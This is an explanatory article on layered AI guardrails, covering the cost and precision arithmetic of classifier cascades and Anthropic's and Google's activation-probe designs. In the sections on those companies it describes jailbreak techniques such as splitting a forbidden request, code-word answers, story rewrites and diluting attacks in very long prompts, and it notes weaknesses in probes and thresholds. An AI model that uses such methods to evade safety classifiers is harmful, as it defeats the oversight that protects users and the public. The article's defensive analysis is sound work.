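# Modular AI guardrails: combining fast classifiers, written policies, language-model judges and human review

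## The four parts of a guardrail and the arithmetic of combining them

A guardrail is software that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI system, then blocks it, flags it or lets it pass. It is separate from the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. That training sometimes fails, and it doesn't cover the particular rules of a pharmacy or a video-game forum. A guardrail lets each of them enforce its own rules without changing the chatbot.

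Designing a guardrail is mostly a matter of trading speed against judgement. A small classifier responds in milliseconds but detects only what its training examples contained. A large language model is slower but can apply a newly written rule. A person can notice that the rule itself is wrong, but costs far more per message than either model. The typical guardrail model also defends against only some harms, according to *Introducing any-guardrail*, a post from the software developer Mozilla.ai. Operators therefore often build a guardrail from four parts: a fast classifier, a policy library, an LLM judge and human reviewers.

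### One message, four parts

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot and a user types, "How much paracetamol is dangerous for a two-year-old?" Nearly everyone who asks this is a worried parent.

The message first reaches the fast classifier, a small trained model that takes in the text and returns a harm score between 0 and 1, here perhaps 0.62. The classifier isn't given the pharmacy's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train such a classifier on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe, and that it infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the pharmacy decides to allow questions about children's doses, someone has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

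In return, the pharmacy gets speed. The quickest classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 2.3 milliseconds to produce a score, or about 38 including the time to convert the text into numbers. The slowest 1% of requests took about 285 milliseconds or more, which matters to anyone who promises users a fixed response time. An activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal numerical states, can require even less computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that obtaining these states requires no extra computation, because the chatbot already produces them while writing its reply. A static guard is a larger classifier. It is a language model, often with several billion parameters, that its developer trained on one fixed list of harm categories.

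The policy library is the set of written rules. It produces no output until another part of the guardrail applies it. One of the pharmacy's rules might forbid help with poisoning anyone, and another might allow questions about overdose as long as the answer gives the number of a poison line. The operator changes a rule by editing its text. *PRIME Guardrails*, a proposed framework for chat and image generators, keeps its rules in a human-readable form together with the action that each one triggers (allow, rewrite or refuse), and editing a rule does not change the models. Storing rules takes almost no computing resources, but each rule adds words for a judge to process.

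The LLM judge receives the message and the relevant rules together and returns a verdict, often with written reasons. Some judges are general models given an instruction, and others are policy-conditioned guards, which are guard models that take the written rules as input at the moment of use. With both kinds, an edited rule applies from the next message, but its effect is hard to predict. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 guardrail systems, tested four general models on the same 1,400 prompts, first with a one-line instruction and then with a longer, policy-style one that listed 11 harm categories. With the longer instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. An operator who rewrites a rule therefore has to test it on the judge that will use it.

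In the same comparison, the general models took between 0.43 and 1.8 seconds to check a user's prompt, and most of the specialised guards took less than a quarter of a second. Price depended more on how the operator ran a model than on which kind it was. An 8-billion-parameter guard that handled prompts one at a time cost more than the open model gpt-oss-120b bought through an API. Running the guard in batches cut its price to about a thirtieth.

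| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Mean delay | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (static guard, strict setting) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 singly, $0.004 in batches |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B (static guard, strict setting) | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 s | $0.129 singly, $0.001 in batches |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
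| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |

Written reasons take a lot of time and computation because the model has to generate them word by word before it reaches a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a reasoning guard produced about 238 tokens (word fragments) per verdict and took about 10 seconds at the median, against 68 milliseconds for a guard that returns only a label. *RealGuard* (2026) shrinks the gap by keeping the reasoning in the model's internal states. It takes 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for an earlier guard of the same size that writes its reasoning out, and is slightly more accurate on requests. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a label-only classifier and a reasoning guard on the same data and found that reasoning took about a hundred times the computation without improving accuracy.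 Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. This is a serious caveat because the main reason to use a judge is to handle new rules and unusual situations for which nobody has trained a classifier.

Suppose the judge returns "unclear" for the paracetamol question. The question then goes to a human reviewer, who can look at the rest of the conversation, the rules and the judge's reasons before making a decision, and who may also object that the rule does not fit the case. Reviewers have to learn any new rule from revised guidance. The parent cannot wait for this, so the chatbot has to give a cautious answer in the meantime, and the reviewer's decision mostly helps with the next such message. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of human review of online videos as review time multiplied by hourly wage,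 and found that every model they tested was cheaper than the professionals. They work at Zefr, a vendor in this market, but the direction of the result is hardly surprising, because their reviewers watched up to a minute of each video.

### Recall, precision and rare harm

Two rates, measured on texts whose correct labels are known, describe how a check behaves. Recall is the share of harmful texts it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. Neither depends on how common harmful texts are in the traffic. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and therefore the share of a reviewer's queue of flagged texts that is harmful. It does depend on how common harmful texts are, and so does F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R).

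If 0.1% of a million messages, or 1,000, are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 950 of them and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 9,990. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, so its precision is about 9% and its F1 score is about 0.16. At one minute per flag, a single reviewer would need more than four working weeks to check them all.

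The same classifier would have a precision of 99.7% and an F1 of about 0.97 on a test set with the proportions that Waibl and colleagues used for prompts, 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless. An operator can therefore learn little from a high benchmark F1 about the queue of flags that real traffic will produce.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from real intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are, and Axelsson expected that a security officer would have stopped checking the alarms by then. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful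 a detector can be.

The formula shows why. If π is the harmful share of traffic, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the chatbot example, perfect recall would raise precision from 8.7% to only 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in a thousand harmless messages.

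The 1% assumption is less certain than the table above might suggest and, if anything, looks slightly low. Waibl and colleagues measured rates of 0.0% to 0.3% for several good systems, but they used only 300 harmless prompts, picked for being unambiguous. Zero flags among 300 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%, which would mean some 13,000 false flags in the million messages. Real traffic is also messier than those prompts. In harmless real-world text traffic, the guards in *PGuard* (2026) flagged on average between 3.7% and 5.1% of users' queries and between 2.3% and 2.8% of responses. At a false-flag rate of 4%, precision in the example drops to about 2%.

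### Checks in parallel

A guardrail can run every check on every message and block the message if any check flags it. This improves recall, because a harmful message has to get past every check, but it also increases wrongful blocks. If n checks each have a false positive rate f and err independently, a harmless message gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For five checks at 1%, this is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, so the guardrail wrongly blocks about 4.9% of harmless messages, or nearly 49,000 in the example.

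This calculation assumes that the five checks err independently. The true figure could be anywhere from 1%, if they all err on the same texts, to 5%, if their errors never overlap. Those limits hold only if every check sees the same text and keeps its 1% rate, and real stacks can break both conditions. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) predicted from separate measurements of each safeguard that a stack of seven would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Some of those safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it, which may explain part of the gap. The paper also found that a threshold set to block 1% of one collection of harmless text did not keep that rate on another. Operators therefore have to measure the assembled guardrail on their own traffic.

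### Checks in a cascade

The alternative is a cascade, in which a cheap check sees everything and passes only some messages to a costlier one. Let c₁ be the cost of the first check per message, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the escalation rate, meaning the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. The average cost per message is then

c₁ + e × c₂.

If the classifier in the running example escalates everything it flags, e is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, which counts harmless messages flagged by mistake. When harm is rare, most of an operator's spending on a judge therefore goes to rechecking harmless messages. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (Ahuja, 2026), a theoretical position paper, uses a formula of the same form for small models that answer easy questions and pass on the hard ones.

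At the prices in the table, sending a million messages to GPT-5.2 costs about $490. If an 8-billion-parameter guard screens them first in batches and GPT-5.2 checks only the 1.1% that are escalated, the total cost is about $10. Average delay falls similarly, but an escalated message waits for both checks, and nine out of ten of the users who wait for both wrote nothing harmful.

The saving comes with lower recall, because the judge receives only the messages that the first stage flags. The recall of the whole cascade therefore cannot exceed that of the first stage. The classifier missed 50 of the 1,000 harmful messages, so if the judge recognises 90% of the other 950, overall recall is 85.5%, lower than for either stage alone. Designers therefore set the first stage to flag generously and accept a higher escalation rate.

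Requiring the judge to confirm each flag raises precision. If the judge wrongly confirms 1% of the 9,990 false flags, about 100 remain next to 855 correct ones, and precision rises from 9% to about 90%. The 1% rate is optimistic, because the judge may well make mistakes on the same harmless messages as the classifier. If it wrongly confirms 10%, precision is about 46%.

A cascade saves money over the judge alone only if c₁ + e × c₂ is less than c₂, which means that the share of traffic the first stage settles must exceed the cost ratio c₁/c₂. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) states the rule in this second form and warns that a cascade can pass the test at launch but fail it later as traffic drifts. A guard that handles prompts singly at $0.129 per thousand cannot save money in front of gpt-oss-120b at $0.064, however few messages it escalates, although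 it may still save time. Ahuja points to the opposite case, in which the first check runs on hardware the operator already owns and adds almost no cost. The cascade is then always affordable, and how much it achieves depends on the quality of the first stage's signal. Activation probes come close to this case.

The simple rule can mislead when there are three stages. *Smart Model Routing* gives an example in which the stages cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The first stage settles only 10% of the traffic, well short of the 50% that the rule requires given the cost ratio between the first two stages. Including it still lowers the average cost from 22 units to 12.8, because it settles messages that the second stage would have sent to the third. Longer chains may not improve accuracy, however. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades of general language models, not guardrails, on five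 benchmarks, and allowing more than two models brought no gain in 118 of 135 comparisons.

### Which messages to escalate

So far the classifier has escalated every message that scores above a single threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the paracetamol question at 0.62 and a message at 0.97 both go to the judge, which can overturn either flag. The other common rule escalates only an uncertain middle band. The guardrail passes messages that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.9 without using the judge, and sends the rest to the judge. This rule needs fewer judge calls, but the judge can't correct the classifier's most confident false positives. For example, a student's question about a famous poisoning case would be blocked if it scored 0.95. Both rules pass a harmful message that scores 0.1.

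The width of the band can be adjusted, and a wider band costs more to run but misses less, as *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) explains.

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the two ideas with people as the second stage. They trained toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments and had each one send a fixed share of comments, from 0.1% to 20%, to a simulated reviewer who was always right. The classifier decided the rest. One rule sent the comments with the highest toxicity score p. The other, the uncertainty rule, sent those with the highest p(1 − p), which are the comments with scores closest to 0.5. The uncertainty rule gave the better combined system at every review share, and changing the rule helped more than changing the classifier.

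But as the share of comments sent for review grew, the toxicity rule overtook the other rule in the number of classifier mistakes found per comment reviewed. Most of those mistakes were false positives, which a reviewer working down the list of high scores eventually reaches. The crossover came sooner on a set of news-site comments, of which about 2.5% were toxic, than on the Wikipedia comments, of which 9.6% were. Harmful content may be rarer still in chatbot traffic. An operator whose main worry is wrongful blocking therefore has a reason to send high-scoring messages to human review as well, regardless of the average result.

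A third approach assigns a cost to mistakes and to reviews, and escalates a message when the expected cost of leaving it unchecked is higher than the cost of a review. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a rule of this kind cut GPT-4o mini's escalations on one moderation dataset from 331 to 148, and its expected cost from $132 to $38. However, two smaller open models gained little on another dataset.

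All of these rules depend on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. If a hundred messages each score 0.8 and the classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of them are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tend to be overconfident. Their scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a middle band catches few messages and misses many errors. The paper recommends temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This moves the probabilities back towards the middle but keeps the messages in the same order, so a harmful message that ranked below thousands of harmless ones still ranks below them.

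### Why language matters to every part

Each of these numbers can change when users write in languages other than English. A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, which rarely exist for low-resource languages (those with little digital text for training), such as Yoruba or Javanese. A change of setting also hurts performance, even within English. The basic classifier of Kivlichan and colleagues ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 97% of the time on Wikipedia and 78% on the news sites.

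The policy library is usually written in the operator's language, so a judge has to apply its rules to messages in other languages, which it may handle poorly. When Waibl and colleagues had a capable model translate test prompts into under-represented languages, 74 of the translations still failed their quality check after five attempts. Human reviewers also need to understand the language. Only about a third of the videos that Levi and colleagues collected were in English, and the rest were in about eleven other languages.

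In a cascade, later stages can't recover harmful messages that the first stage misses. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages in English and 60% in Yoruba, no judge behind it can raise the Yoruba rate above 60%, however well it understands the language. False positives are also uneven across languages. Suppose 5% of the million messages are in Yoruba, and the false positive rate is 5% for those messages and 1% for the rest. Yoruba users then receive about a fifth of all the false flags.

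## Anthropic and Google: cheap probes that call in a stronger classifier

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described a cascade that starts with an activation probe. The probe takes almost no compute, so an operator can run it on every message and use a more compute-intensive classifier only on the few that look suspicious. Both cascades target a small number of severe harms. Anthropic's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's covers cyberattacks.

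### Training data from a written constitution

Anthropic's design builds on *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which began with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. The chemical-weapons version permitted help with common medications and high-school chemistry, and forbade help with acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers used software to vary the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and recasting them in known styles of attack. They added harmless queries from contractors and trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on the combined data to act as classifiers.

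A constitution resembles a policy library, but the finished classifier never receives its text, so a changed rule has no effect until Anthropic generates new examples and retrains the classifier. That is still much quicker than paying people to label thousands of messages. The constitution's list of permitted content was essential for limiting wrongful refusals because it supplies the harmless examples most similar to the forbidden ones.

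Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype, meaning a single method of getting detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and none of them got all ten target questions answered. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice. A later version, trained with a much longer permitted list, blocked 95% of a set of unfamiliar attacks, while the chatbot's own training blocked 14%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, mentions that a bug bounty eventually found one universal jailbreak.

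### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's message and another for the chatbot's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a harmless-looking text, or they could have the chatbot answer in code words. An answer about "food flavourings" seems innocent without the question that gave the phrase another meaning.

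These attacks make the chatbot less competent, so the attacker gets worse answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that lowers the score less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate message and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which processes the question and the answer together. It scores the question, then rescores the exchange every few tokens while the chatbot is writing, so it can stop an answer partway through. They found that the existing message classifier did this job well without special training. The new arrangement cost 50% more to run, because the larger of the two original classifiers now had to process all the answers as well.

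To bring the cost down, they put a smaller exchange classifier in front, about a third of the size and cost of the main one. It escalated about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade formula from the previous section gives

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.433.

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this cost (0.333), the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Making the main classifier cheaper or calling it less often could therefore save at most the remaining 23%.

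The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a newer main classifier and a more efficient software pipeline had already produced a threefold reduction. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself, less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts from the rounded figures.

### How the probe works

A probe removes most of the remaining cost. As Claude processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe joins the lists from all layers into one vector, ψₜ for token t, then multiplies it by a set of trained weights W and adds a constant b:

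zₜ = W · ψₜ + b.

The result is a logit, a raw score that is positive if the exchange is probably harmful and negative if it is probably harmless. The sigmoid function, σ, converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. When the probe used every layer, about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks succeeded, and the share rose as the researchers removed layers.

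Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to produce a score at every token. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. One is to average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Without this step, one alarming word in a biology lesson could cut off the whole answer. If a single token scores 8 and the fifteen around it score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the lesson continues. A passage that explains how to make a toxin should score high for many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. Windows much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

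The other change concerns the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let y be 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and let ℓ be the cross-entropy penalty, which is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The loss for one exchange is

loss = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest for the tokens the probe scores highest. The constant τ controls how concentrated the weights are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, and a very large τ spreads it almost evenly across all tokens. Anthropic's researchers set τ to 1.

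The weighting helps when, for example, two answers share an opening paragraph but one goes on to describe a weapon and the other a school experiment. If every token counted equally, training would push the score of the shared opening up in one case and down in the other, and it would settle at a 50% probability of harm, even though the opening is harmless. With the weights, early tokens that already score low barely count. For smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third token receives 98.7% of the weight. The probe therefore learns mainly from the harmful passage in a harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, training mainly penalizes the highest scores, because a single false alarm would end the answer.

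Each change lowered the success rate of attacks, and the two together lowered it most. On about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the system, the probe did better than the small external classifier and almost as well as the main one, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions, so an operator would not want it to refuse messages by itself.

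### Why two unlike classifiers work well together

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange also goes to the Haiku classifier, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero, though the real threshold may differ. A student asks how nerve agents affect an enzyme. The probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −5, so the final score is −1.15 and the system answers. For a disguised request for a synthesis route, the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −1, so the final score is 1.75 and the system refuses. A cascade in which the classifier's verdict replaced the probe's would have allowed the second request.

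Averaging helps only if the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. Anthropic trained them on the same kinds of examples, so the difference has to come mainly from their inputs and how they process them. The Haiku classifier interprets the text with its own, smaller network, while the probe uses the protected chatbot's activations, which already reflect the chatbot's processing of the text. The chatbot has to decode a disguised request to answer it, and its activations may contain traces of the decoded meaning. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

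They do show that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. When the researchers ranked the recorded attacks by score, these two agreed less than the two external classifiers did. Combining them also stopped more attacks than combining the external classifiers, although the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights can't explain much of their advantage.

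### What the four systems cost and whom they refused

| System | Protected model | Relative compute | Share of production traffic refused | Serious failures in testing | 95% interval per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
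| Small classifier, then main classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Ignoring the probe's own compute, its cascade uses 0.055 units of compute per exchange, compared with 0.433 for the cascade with the small classifier. This is 7.9 times less, consistent with the saving of roughly eight times that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the probe cascade adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

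The new system refuses 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the old design refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Anthropic's summary describes an 87% drop, but it uses the 2025 figure of 0.38%, which came from a different constitution and a small sample. The new system's rate is higher than that of either intermediate system. In a million queries, it would refuse about 500, while the cascade with the small classifier would refuse about 360. Anthropic may have accepted more refusals in exchange for an eightfold reduction in computation, or the difference may reflect a different model and a different month of traffic.

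The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. It is the share of queries the system would have refused, including any it would have been right to refuse. About one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

### Whether the final system is harder to break

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, based on attacks by people they paid to find weaknesses. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The old design had 0.019 such failures per thousand queries, and the final system had 0.005.

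The lower figure is based on a single failure. The intervals in the table, which treat failures as independent rare events, overlap across most of their range. If the final system had failed at the same rate as the old one, the expected number of failures in 198,000 queries would have been 3.7, and testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Even this probably overstates the evidence of improvement, because the queries were not independent, and one person may send thousands of them while refining a single method.

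The tests also differed in ways that make the rates hard to compare. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades. It raised the top reward to $35,000, cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, and gave participants sample questions with the marking scheme. Some of these changes help attackers, while the lower rewards may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. The protected model changed too. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their comparison of the old design with the exchange classifier, because such a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. That argument is weaker for the final system, because its probe uses the protected model's activations.

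The evidence for judging the question and answer together is better. The three systems that do so had 8 serious failures in a combined 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the old design. Four attacks on the old design got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and finding one took 27 hours on average. One attack did the same against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours of work. Nobody in the bounty programme achieved this against the final system in about 1,700 hours.

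A bounty programme doesn't include every kind of attacker. No participant found a method that got fully detailed answers to every question from the cascade with the small classifier, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers may not even need to defeat the classifiers. During the 2025 tests, a software fault sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The numbers show at most that adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the cascade needed, without any visible loss of robustness.

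### Google's probes and the problem of very long prompts

The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) check only the user's side of conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's chatbots. Cyberattacks are difficult for any guardrail because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

The researchers tracked nine kinds of error. Four are false alarms, which occur on ordinary short prompts, on very long ones, and on harmless security questions (such as how a famous data breach happened) asked either singly or over several turns. The other five are missed attacks, which may be short, long, built up over a conversation, based on published jailbreaks, or rewritten as stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro. To choose a threshold, the researchers combined the error rates into a weighted average. A false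 alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a security question 2. Ordinary traffic has the largest weight because attacks are rare among real prompts.

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but the simplest probes failed on prompts that long. Training on long prompts is expensive, so the researchers trained on short ones and tested on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The basic probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a malicious request of 100 tokens makes up only about 0.01% of the average. It missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

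The opposite approach smooths the scores over a few tokens and takes the highest value anywhere in the prompt. A linear probe that did this missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. In a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens, some passage is likely to score high by chance.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two ideas. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest average:

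score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), where j runs from t − 9 to t.

Here vⱼ is the harm score of token j and αⱼ is the weight that the attention mechanism gives it. Averaging within the window guards against isolated spikes, much as Anthropic's 16-token smoothing does, and taking the maximum prevents dilution. The full probe passes activations from one middle layer of Gemini through a small neural network and then through ten such attention mechanisms. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better overall but cost 22 times as much to train. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at probes that take maxima. Anthropic cut the recorded exchanges to 20,000 tokens when it compared probes with classifiers, so its comparison does not show how its probe would handle prompts as long as Google's.

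| Check | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 16.8% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.1% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
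| Selected probe | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the prompted model. Kramár and colleagues found that both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer weighted errors than any probe by their main measure, although they write at one point that their best probe outperforms all the language models. But when they gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe did better than both, with a weighted error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. An operator who cares more about wrongful flags than about missed attacks could reasonably prefer the probe, even ignoring its price.

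The table also supports Anthropic's finding that probes and language models make different mistakes. The selected probe missed fewer published jailbreaks and fewer long attacks than Flash, and raised fewer false alarms on security questions. Flash was much better at recognising an attack inside a story. In conversations of several turns, it missed 14% of attacks, compared with 26% for the probe.

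### Two thresholds

Google's cascade uses the middle-band rule from the previous section. Only prompts that score between the two thresholds go to Flash, and Flash's classification replaces the probe's. In Anthropic's system, every exchange that scores above a single threshold goes to the stronger classifier, and the probe's score still counts in the final decision.

Kramár and colleagues developed an efficient way to choose the two thresholds. They start with Flash judging every prompt, then move prompts to the probe, working inwards from both ends of the probe's ranking. At each step, they move prompts from whichever end adds the least error per Flash call saved. Some of these moves reduce the total error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. The best cascade can therefore be more accurate than Flash alone.

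In the researchers' tests, combining a probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, though the difference was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. One setting did this at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe is nearly free and the prompts sent to Flash are of average length, that means sending Flash about 2% of prompts. For the setting with the lowest error, the researchers give this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. They also compared the settings on the test data itself, which they defend by saying that only one quantity varied. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Pro gave worse results at every level of cost.

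The method can also produce cascades that choose at random between two pairs of thresholds, which helps meet an exact budget. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for security, because an attacker could resend the same prompt until it happened to get through.

A probe alone would still raise too many false alarms for most purposes. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught 91% of short attacks. At the harm rate of 0.1% assumed in the previous section, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. The stronger model is needed to sort them, but it doesn't reliably stop determined attackers. Flash missed a fifth of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence. This is in tension with Anthropic's statement that a chatbot's internal states are much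 harder to manipulate than its final output. However, the two companies tested different probes on different subjects, and weapons chemistry may be easier to tell apart from ordinary conversation than hacking is from programming.

### Results by language

Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues report results by language. Sharma and colleagues translated some training examples and included translation among their test attacks. This should help against people who switch languages to avoid detection, but it doesn't show how often the system wrongly refuses, for example, a pharmacist who writes in Yoruba. An average can hide such a problem. If 1% of traffic were in a language where the system refused 1% of harmless queries, those users would face twenty times the average refusal rate of 0.05% but add only 0.01 percentage points to that average.

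A probe may work well in other languages because a large chatbot often handles them better than a small classifier does, and the probe can draw on that ability. But tokenizers tend to split words in low-resource languages into more tokens. A window of 10 or 16 tokens then covers less meaning, so the best window for English may not suit those languages.

### What the companies have deployed

According to Kramár and colleagues, Google's findings have informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. In describing this deployment, they do not say which probe Google chose or how often it calls in a stronger model.

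Anthropic's more recent models have made the trade-off between safety and wrongful blocking much more visible to users. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for the general public and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations and has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic could do this without training two chatbots because the guardrail is separate from the chatbot. At launch in June, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many queries and the new safeguards cover far more subjects.

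When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers instead. A false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer, so Anthropic can set its thresholds more cautiously than it could if every alarm led to a refusal.

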